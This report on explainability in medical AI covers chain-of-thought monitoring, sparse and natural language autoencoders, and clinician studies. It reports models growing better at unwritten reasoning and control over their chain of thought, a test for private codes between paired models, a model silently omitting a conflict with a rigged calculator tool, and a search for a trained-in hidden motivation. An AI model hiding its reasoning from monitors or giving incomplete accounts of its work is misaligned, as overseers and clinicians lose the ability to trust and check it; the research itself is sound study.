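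By late 2026, developers were reporting that models were becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing any steps, and how much they can control what they write. Models that predict text better also solve more problems without written steps, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers conclude that this kind of monitoring will become harder as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between better text prediction and unwritten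 reasoning.

Anthropic has seen the same trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The developers are mainly worried about misbehaviour, but the trend also affects clinicians who read the reasoning as evidence. Suppose a model must adjust a drug dose for kidney function. If it can get the arithmetic right only by writing it down, it probably used the written calculation, and a pharmacist who finds an error there has probably found the cause of a wrong dose. A model that can do the arithmetic internally might write a correct calculation beside a dose it reached another way.

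The clinician can still judge the text as an argument, by checking that the findings it cites are in the record and that the diagnosis follows from them. This may show that a diagnosis is poorly supported, but it won't expose a cue that the model used and the text leaves out. If the text gives no worrying reason, this is weaker evidence that none influenced the diagnosis in a newer model than in an older one.

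### Guidelines and retrieved sources

A citation is different because the cited document exists outside the model. Anyone can check whether a guideline is real and current, whether it contains the recommendation, and whether it applies to the patient. If so, the guideline supports the recommendation even if the model made it for another reason. For instance, a model might pick an antibiotic because a note mentioned it, then cite a guideline that does recommend it for the patient's infection.

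Someone has to open the sources a language model cites to check that they support its statements. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o with web search, now an old model, lacked support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

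Many medical systems search a library of documents and add the most relevant passages to the model's input. The software can record which passages the model received, so a developer can remove one and see whether the answer changes. But an outdated guideline among those passages could plausibly make the answer wrong, since one false line was enough to switch most answers in Afolabi and colleagues' test. Checking the answer against the outdated guideline would not reveal the error, because the two would agree.

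### Rewriting activations as features

Another approach is to ignore what the model writes and read its activations. Superposition can make single units hard to interpret, so a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping features. It learns a large dictionary of features, each with its own direction, and rewrites every activation as a sum of a few of them:

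ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength, which is never negative. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation h and the rebuilt one. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. (Many newer versions simply limit the number of active features.)

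The earlier example with two units and three features shows what the penalty does. The directions were (1, 0) for a pacemaker, (−0.5, 0.87) for a fracture and (−0.5, −0.87) for fluid. Take an X-ray whose activation is (−1, −1.73), and set b to zero and λ to 0.1:

| Description | Squared error | Total strength | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No features | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 3 × fluid, 1 × pacemaker, 1 × fracture | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
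| 2 × fluid | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

The last two descriptions both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty favours the one with a single feature. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the feature's strength, since 1.95 × fluid has a slightly lower loss than 2 × fluid. In practice, the autoencoder has to learn the directions from many activations, and they may not match ideas a doctor would recognise.

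### Naming a feature and testing it

A newly trained feature has only a number, so researchers name it by collecting the images or passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. An autoencoder can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to propose descriptions and help score them. One way to score a description is to test how well a model can use it to predict which new examples will activate the feature.

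A good score shows only that the description predicts the feature's activations. A feature named "fluid in the lungs" might respond to chest drains instead, if most of the examples with fluid also had drains. Testing it on patients with fluid but no drain would show which one it responds to, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with collapsed lungs.

The next question is whether the model uses the feature. Researchers change its strength and add the difference to the activation:

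new activation = h + (new strength − old strength) × dᵢ

In the example, lowering the fluid feature from 2 to 0 moves the activation from (−1, −1.73) to (0, 0). If the model then stops reporting fluid, and a random change of the same size does not have this effect, the feature probably matters. If the model still reports fluid, it may not use the feature, or another part of the network may have compensated.

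### Sparse autoencoders in medical models

Researchers have begun to apply these tools to medical networks. PathAI's *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) found single features that correlated strongly with the number of cells of a particular type, such as plasma cells, in a tissue image. A network trained on everyday photographs had no such features.

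Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a language model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The features their autoencoder found included pacemakers, tubes, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. When they changed the strength of features, the reports changed as intended only some of the time. A sensible medical name is therefore poor evidence on its own that a feature explains a report.

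Work on general language models gives more reasons for caution. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them usually made the model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had evidently missed information that mattered. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team found that a simple linear classifier trained directly on activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, and gave autoencoders a lower priority.

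Another obstacle is the number of feature activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions, many of them about syntax or particular words. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole message before training the autoencoder. In a preliminary experiment, a language model chose the averaged features as the fuller description of a message 77% of the time. However, they were worse for telling one message from nine others, succeeding 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features. In one example, when a model gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the ordinary features concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

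The second network may not always be necessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single units of a language model can steer its behaviour about as well as trained tools. The units detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A hospital that suspects a fault, such as reliance on a scanner's marker, would therefore probably do better to label some examples and train a simple classifier on the activations. The case for a sparse autoencoder is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, since it doesn't need labels.

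### Translating activations into sentences

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using examples with known answers. Researchers can build these examples only when they already know something about what the activations contain.

The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this requirement. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description, and the second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for reducing

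‖h − rebuilt activation‖²

A description that leaves out important information should make the activation harder to rebuild. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, so the researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

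The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the descriptions matched something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, a description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They then rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's activation. This made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

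Another case is closer to clinical use, where a model might call on a dosing calculator. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. The answer was correct, but a reader could have wrongly assumed that it came from the tool.

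### How far the developers trust the translations

The descriptions often contain false details. For text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims did not fall noticeably during training.

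Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming important findings by other methods. False statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect than false details about the input, which readers can easily check against the original text. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens (short pieces of text) for every activation.

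In one test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts when it had the descriptions, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools.

Tools that need less compute produce single words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) introduced the J++ lens, which applies one linear map at each layer to read out the concepts represented there. The lens identifies intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessor.

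By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey's team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Clinical use would be harder in one respect. Safety researchers can learn a lot from a theme, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but a clinical decision may depend on one drug, dose or laboratory value. The tools' descriptions are most often wrong about such specific details.

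## Adapting explanation tools to hospital data and clinical work

Most explanation tools were first developed for photographs or for tables with no missing values. Hospital data can be far larger and full of gaps, and the person reading the explanation is usually busy with other work.

### Scans and slides

Suppose a network shrinks a chest CT scan 32-fold in each direction before its last convolutional layer, as DenseNet-121 does with X-rays. If pixels are 0.7 mm wide and slices are 1 mm apart, each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers a block of about 22 by 22 by 32 mm. A lung nodule 8 mm across fills less than 2% of that block, so the map can't show whether the network responded to the nodule or to a blood vessel beside it.

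One adaptation is to use the map only to choose which block to test. Software can divide the hottest block into 8 mm cubes, replace each in turn with ordinary lung tissue and rerun the network each time. This takes 36 runs, compared with about 75,000 for the whole scan, but it finds nothing if the hottest block is the wrong one.

A pathology slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side. If a developer shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs, each pixel covers about a tenth of a millimetre, the width of several cells. A heat map made from that image can't locate an abnormal nucleus because the image no longer shows individual nuclei. Developers therefore cut the slide into about 150,000 tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, and the network combines the results. An explanation tool can rank the tiles and display the top few to a pathologist at full magnification. The ranking still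 needs testing, since attention weights can mix evidence for and against a diagnosis.

### Old, overlapping and missing results

Monitors record heart rate continuously, but a laboratory may measure lactate only a few times a day. Software often fills the gaps by copying the last result forward. Suppose a patient's lactate was 4.0 at 2 a.m., the team gave fluids, and nobody repeated the test. If an alarm sounds at 10 a.m. and the explanation lists "lactate 4.0" first, the explanation is faithful to the model, but the result is eight hours old. Developers can give the model the age of each result as an extra input. They can also show that age in the explanation, as in "lactate 4.0, eight hours ago", so that a nurse knows which test to repeat.

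When a screen shows only the three factors that add most to a patient's predicted risk, correlated tests can push an important problem off the list. Creatinine and urea, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose kidney failure adds 12 percentage points to a patient's predicted risk and the model relies on both tests equally, so that each gets 6 points. Heart rate gets 8, and breathing rate and temperature get 5 each. If developers add a third kidney test and the 12 points are again split evenly, each kidney test gets 4 points and all three drop off the list, even though the patient's kidney function hasn't changed. Adding up the points by organ before ranking them puts the kidneys at the top with 12 points.

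A missing test result can be informative, because doctors tend to order lactate tests for patients who worry them. Suppose 40 of 200 tested patients died (20%), compared with 16 of 800 untested patients (2%). If developers fill each missing result with a normal value of 1.5, the model learns that 1.5 means low risk, and the explanation attributes an untested patient's low risk to a normal lactate result. If developers add a separate yes-or-no input for whether anyone ordered the test, the explanation can show its effect separately. The doctor can then see that a low risk estimate partly reflects a colleague's decision not to test.

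### One alarm in intensive care

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from emergency medicine. The intensive care staff considered a hypothetical model that uses a patient's vital signs to update its estimate of cardiac arrest risk every few minutes. In the scenario, the model warns that a patient is at imminent risk, which the doctor had not suspected.

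Suppose the attribution program lists falling oxygen saturation, falling blood pressure and age as the inputs behind an alarm. The doctor already knows the patient's age, diagnosis and treatment. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that naming age doesn't help if the doctor would respond the same way at any age. The alarm itself may be redundant if the patient is already on the way to surgery for the problem.

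Staff also have very little time. A warning that comes five minutes before the arrest leaves one minute for reading the screen and examining the patient if a nurse needs one minute to reach the bed and the team needs three to prepare drugs and equipment.

A short list can still be useful in that minute. If only the oxygen reading has changed, the nurse can check whether the sensor has slipped off. If blood pressure is falling too, a loose sensor is a less likely cause and the nurse should call the team. The list doesn't explain why the pressure is falling, so the team can't use it to choose between fluids and a drug. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that what-if explanations and examples of similar patients would only overload staff then.

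Raghupathi (2026), in *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*, argues that systems should sometimes suppress explanations in emergencies such as cardiac arrest, because a comprehensive explanation delays treatment. This is a good argument against long explanations, but not against a two-line explanation that prompts someone to check a sensor. The emergency clinicians in Toronto valued a list of important factors because it would direct their attention quickly.

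### Two explanations for the same alarm

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a model that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient will deteriorate. Each participant saw two cases in which the model was right but two explanation methods disagreed about the top three factors. In one case, the first method ranked highest the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's ordinary alarm, while the second method left it out. In the other, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

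Most of them did not mind the disagreement, as long as the prediction was accurate. One senior doctor said different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alarm seriously even with a poor explanation, and then work out what was wrong with the patient.

It is sensible to treat an alarm as a prompt to examine the patient. But both alarms in the study were correct, and on a real ward nobody knows in advance which ones are. The study therefore doesn't show how staff would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. Some staff also judged the explanations by how well they matched their own view of the patient. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because it fitted what he or she already believed, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model.

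Ten of the 14 participants wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate. Length of stay was less useful, since everyone knows that patients who stay longer run more risks. Participants expected junior staff to need explanations most, and expected to rely on explanations less themselves as they gained experience with a tool.

### Bar charts, what-ifs and rules

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed three explanations of one prediction to 15 German professionals, mostly cardiologists. The model, trained on laboratory results from 118 patients, estimated the risk that heart failure would suddenly worsen. The participants ranked the explanations from 1 (best) to 3:

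| Explanation | Average rank | Ranked first by | Typical complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP bar chart | 1.26 | 12 | No normal ranges or trends |
| Table of what-if scenarios | 2.20 | 1 | Too many numbers to read quickly |
| Rule using two laboratory values | 2.53 | 2 | Says what a cardiologist already knows |

The bar chart's popularity is evidence that it is easy to read, but not that it is faithful to the model. Ten participants liked that it agreed with their own experience.

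The what-if table caused more serious misunderstandings. Six participants initially read its separate scenarios as one patient's results over time. One cardiologist thought the table showed which treatments to pursue, while another warned that it might lead someone to wrongly give a blood transfusion just to raise haemoglobin. The second cardiologist also objected to a scenario with a sodium level of 155, calling it incompatible with life. That overstates the danger, but the value is well above the normal range and a strange target to show a doctor. Labelling the table "these changes would alter the model's estimate, not necessarily the patient's risk" would help, as would limiting which values the search may change.

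Eight participants wanted a combination of explanations. One suggested showing the bar chart by default and the what-if table on a click. Others cared more about changes in risk than about the current estimate. A risk of 83% meant little to one cardiologist, but a tenfold increase would be a reason to phone the patient.

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians for *Clinicians' Voice*. The clinicians preferred feature scores to what-if explanations and rules, but some found the scores suspiciously simple for a complex decision, and one called them almost "not believable".

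### Something to act on

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, tested a mock-up with 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The mock-up showed the risk that a patient's treatment would fail to control the virus, and the factors behind that estimate. One participant saw little use in the risk estimate, since the patient's viral load already made the risk apparent, and needed "something to intervene on."

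These staff often found factors other than lab results useful. Homeless patients may have nowhere to receive their medication, and others miss appointments because they fear the bill. One participant said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, that would be the first thing to fix. Providing transport may well be worthwhile, but the score shows only what the model used, so providing it might not halve the risk.

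Another participant would open the explanation only when the model's estimate differed from their own. This saves time, and a disagreement is a good reason to look more closely. But a clinician who makes the same mistake as the model won't open the explanation that might have exposed it.

### Evidence that the model works

Many clinicians ask for facts about the model that an explanation of a single prediction cannot provide. About half of Röber and colleagues' participants brought up training data or validation without being asked. Three of the eight who discussed trust said they would trust a model that had been tested and certified, much as they trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works.

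In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how many patients the model had learned from, where those patients came from and whom the developers had excluded, to judge whether the model applied to the patient in front of them. They found AUROC hard to use and preferred sensitivity and specificity at the threshold where they would make a decision.

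Mingels and colleagues describe the misuse of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. People have used it to help choose the first treatment, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate. A list of the most important factors could look reasonable in both situations, but a statement of which patients the tool is for would expose the mistake. The interviewees disagreed about how to enforce such limits. Some AI experts wanted the software to block its use for unsuitable patients or show a warning, but some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves or expected people to ignore yet another pop-up.

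*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, a later reanalysis of the same interviews, reports that clinicians cared more about how to interpret and act on an output than about the model's inner workings. Some learned by experimenting. For an unusually fit 80-year-old, one clinician would enter an age of 70 and see how the prediction changed. This what-if explanation correctly shows how the model responds to age, but it would take a test on real patients to show whether entering 70 gives a better prediction for a fit 80-year-old.

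All these studies are small, and people who agree to an interview about AI may be unusually interested in it. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose clinicians who already knew about such tools. Of the 26 clinicians Mingels and colleagues invited, 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time, so the busiest doctors may be missing. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) is based on interviews with seven intensive care staff in Bristol, none of them consultants, because staffing problems prevented their recruitment. The Australian, German and American participants also judged prototypes away from the pressure of a shift.

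### Keeping explanations working

An explanation can change even when the patient and the model stay the same. Suppose each year of age adds half a percentage point to a model's risk estimate, and SHAP compares every patient with the hospital's current average. When the average age is 60, a 70-year-old gets 5 points for age. If the hospital opens a ward for older people and the average rises to 72, the same patient gets −1 point, and age now appears to lower the risk. Developers can prevent this by fixing the comparison group. They can also record which version of the group was used for each explanation.

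Tonekaboni and colleagues want explanations to reflect clinical differences between patients and to stay the same when developers alter the model's design. But two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, so a faithful explanation may have to change when one replaces the other. Forcing it to stay the same would hide the change from the staff who most need to know about it. It would be better to tell them about the update and show them a few past cases for which the explanation now gives different main factors.

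Computing time limits which explanations a hospital can offer. At the speeds Costa da Silva recorded for lymph node images, SHAP would take almost 25 days to explain all 150,000 tiles of a large slide, and Grad-CAM under two hours. Running SHAP on only the top 20 tiles would take less than five minutes, which may be acceptable for a pathology report but not for a cardiac arrest alarm.

Explanations also have to appear alongside or within the software people already use. Wu and colleagues designed their mock-up to accompany Epic, a widely used record system that showed the clinic's staff long tables of data. The mock-up's timeline numbered the visits instead of dating them, and participants struggled to tell how old the information was. The people Mingels and colleagues interviewed wanted a summary inside their existing software, with details available on request. Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and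 Reyes similarly argue in *Explainable AI in medicine* that explanations should adapt to the user and the situation, and that current methods are too inflexible for this.

Someone also has to check the explanations after the software goes live. Most of the Dutch clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess a model themselves, so they relied on developers, review boards and regulators. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clinicians at a Danish online psychiatry service wanted to keep receiving evaluation results after they had started to trust a model.

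As a simple check, a hospital could keep a file of past alarms, rerun the model on them after every update and review any whose main factors have changed. It could also count the top factors each month. Suppose it starts measuring lactate in all 1,000 patients from the earlier example. A model that relied only on whether someone had ordered the test would now predict 200 deaths instead of 56, and "lactate test ordered" would become the main factor for everyone. Staff would see the fault in the monthly count before enough outcomes had accumulated to show that the predictions were wrong. These checks require access to both the model and the patient records, so the hospital and the supplier should agree before installation on who will run them.

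## What clinicians and patients do with explanations

Clinicians can say in an interview what they want from an explanation, but not whether it will improve their decisions. To test that, researchers give people cases with known answers and compare their decisions with and without explanations. People can err by following the model when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance).

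### Measuring reliance

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, researchers can count how often a person's final answer matches the model's, separately for right and wrong advice. Numerical estimates need a finer measure. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with the estimates and explanations. The researchers measured the model's influence as

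weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward the model's estimate, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. The average in this study was 0.65 before the explanations appeared, which is the weight for a sonographer who first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213.

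Whether that influence was justified depends on which estimate was closer to the true age. If the fetus is 216 days old, the model's estimate was closer, so relying on it was appropriate and ignoring it would have been under-reliance. If the fetus is 205 days old, the sonographer's initial estimate was closer, and moving to 213 was over-reliance.

### Persuasive text and lay people

Average accuracy can hide both kinds of error. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 people without medical training each judge whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. The researchers chose the photographs so that their model was right about exactly 10. They randomly assigned each person to see the model's prediction and confidence alone or with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis,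 or a paragraph written by the language model GPT-4V.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written paragraph | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Judged by the last column, the written paragraph was the best explanation, but it also did the most damage when the AI was wrong. The overall figure simply combines the other two according to how often the AI was right:

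(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7

If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 70% of the time, the gain would shrink to about 3 points, and below 61% they would do worse with the written paragraphs than with no AI. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data needs the two separate figures, because the average applies only to a model with the same accuracy.

The paragraphs rarely invented features, but more often exaggerated ambiguous ones. When the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a real warning sign that this mole partly showed. Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from low-quality paragraphs than from low-quality heat maps or similar images, so they were evidently not judging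 the text by its medical content. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

### Doctors with the same kinds of explanation

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of many skin diseases. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, with a gain of 25.8 points when doctors saw the prediction alone and 17.7 when they also saw a written paragraph. Zewe reports that doctors did best with the prediction alone. Their average gain was larger in that case, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

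According to the abstract of the 2025 preprint, experienced doctors benefited whether or not the AI was right, but the preprint's results support only the weaker claim that wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. Accounts of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 use the weaker claim. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, for example, the doctors' accuracy "held steady" when the AI was wrong. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same gains as the preprint, 17.7 and 25.8 points, and adds that the difference was not significant.

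Even the weaker claim makes the doctors look somewhat better than they were, because they were right only 11.5% of the time on their own and so had few correct answers for bad advice to spoil. Their results also suggest that they often relied on the AI too little. Copying the AI every time would have given the right first choice in about 79% of cases, but the doctors reached 33%. The right diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so many of them probably put the AI's answer second or third.

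A comparison with 320 medical students gives better evidence that experience protects people. The students did the same task and followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. However, one of the measures behind this comparison reflects diagnostic ability as well as deference. Xu and colleagues call people deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still get both of two such cases wrong, and so count as deferential, 78% of the time. This also weakens the finding that deferential people had the lowest accuracy without AI, because poor diagnosticians are more likely to meet the definition whether or not they follow the AI.

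The written paragraphs did have one clear benefit for doctors, which was to make their confidence a better guide to whether their diagnosis was right. Confidence and accuracy were almost uncorrelated without AI (0.08), but with the paragraphs the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist. Among lay people, however, the paragraphs made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

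### Explanations of wrong advice

An explanation that reveals a bad reason should help people reject a wrong answer. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which heat maps did little to help clinicians do this. In the experiment, 457 clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss.

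Bihorac also describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases after a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Half could consult accurate AI advice throughout, and they averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning. The other half averaged 73.3%, because the researchers had planted errors in the AI's advice on three of the cases. One patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis, but the AI suggested ALS and cited a test of the muscles and nerves that was not in the doctors' information, so anyone who looked for the test would have found the error. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all 44 doctors took it, or what effect the false reasons added, because no group saw the wrong diagnoses alone.

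*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

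Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. They measured how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 (for the list, its first item):

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis alone | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
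| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

The radiologists accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but the reasoning made no visible difference compared with the diagnosis alone. They also followed 94.0% of the right diagnoses that came with wrong reasoning, which suggests they were not checking the reasoning closely.

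Some of the gain may have come from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. This check leaves out the cases where the format of the AI's output might matter most, and a different adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured the reasoning. In another analysis, adjusting for decision time and text length reduced the gain over no AI from 12.2 points to 4.6. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 helped these radiologists, but it gives weaker support for a benefit from the reasoning.

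### Rejecting correct advice

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, found that doctors did more damage by trusting AI too little than by trusting it too much, although most warnings about medical AI concern too much trust. Their 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's verdict, and with the verdict plus annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists, 75 were other doctors or trainees, and the AI was right about 80% of the scans.

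People tended to reject correct advice when they were unsure. The annotations made this less common and improved accuracy, especially on difficult scans that did show a bleed. This may be because an annotation shows readers where on the scan to look for the bleed themselves. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border cannot similarly check whether the border is irregular enough to matter.

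The AI's accuracy also affects whether over-reliance or under-reliance causes more errors. In this experiment the AI was right on 40 scans and wrong on 10, so rejecting a tenth of its correct advice would cause four errors, and accepting nearly a third of its wrong advice would cause three. If the AI were right only half the time, over-reliance would cause more errors at the same rates.

When the AI was right, advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, that means being right about 88% of the time. The comparison includes the benefit of the AI's diagnosis itself, so it overstates what the annotations contributed. Correct advice with annotations did not make reading significantly faster.

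The sonographers also tended to under-rely on their model. Their average error was 23.5 days alone and 15.7 days with the model's help, but the model's own average error was 9.4 days, so on average they would have done better to copy it. With explanations, they under-relied more than twice as often as they over-relied. Their reluctance is more surprising because they had not trained to estimate age by eye from an image.

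### What the explanation adds to the prediction

An experiment that compares AI with explanations to no AI cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions. Fewer experiments isolate the effect of the explanations, and those that do tend to find small average gains.

The model in Nicolson and colleagues' study explained each estimate by showing parts of training images that resembled parts of the new image, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week fetus seen before. With these explanations, the average error fell from 15.7 days to 14.3, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The explained estimates also always came last, so practice could account for some of the change. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an average accuracy of 79.9% when they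 saw predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations modelled on dermatologists' own. That gain is probably real (p = 0.013), but only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Individual differences were even larger among the sonographers. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Those who later rated the explanations as more helpful had generally improved more (the correlation between their rating and the change in error was −0.74). Nicolson and colleagues found no factor known in advance, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, that predicted who would benefit, though ten people are too few to rule one out. Until someone finds such a factor, a hospital could test each clinician on old cases with and without explanations, and switch explanations off for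 those who do worse with them.

### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

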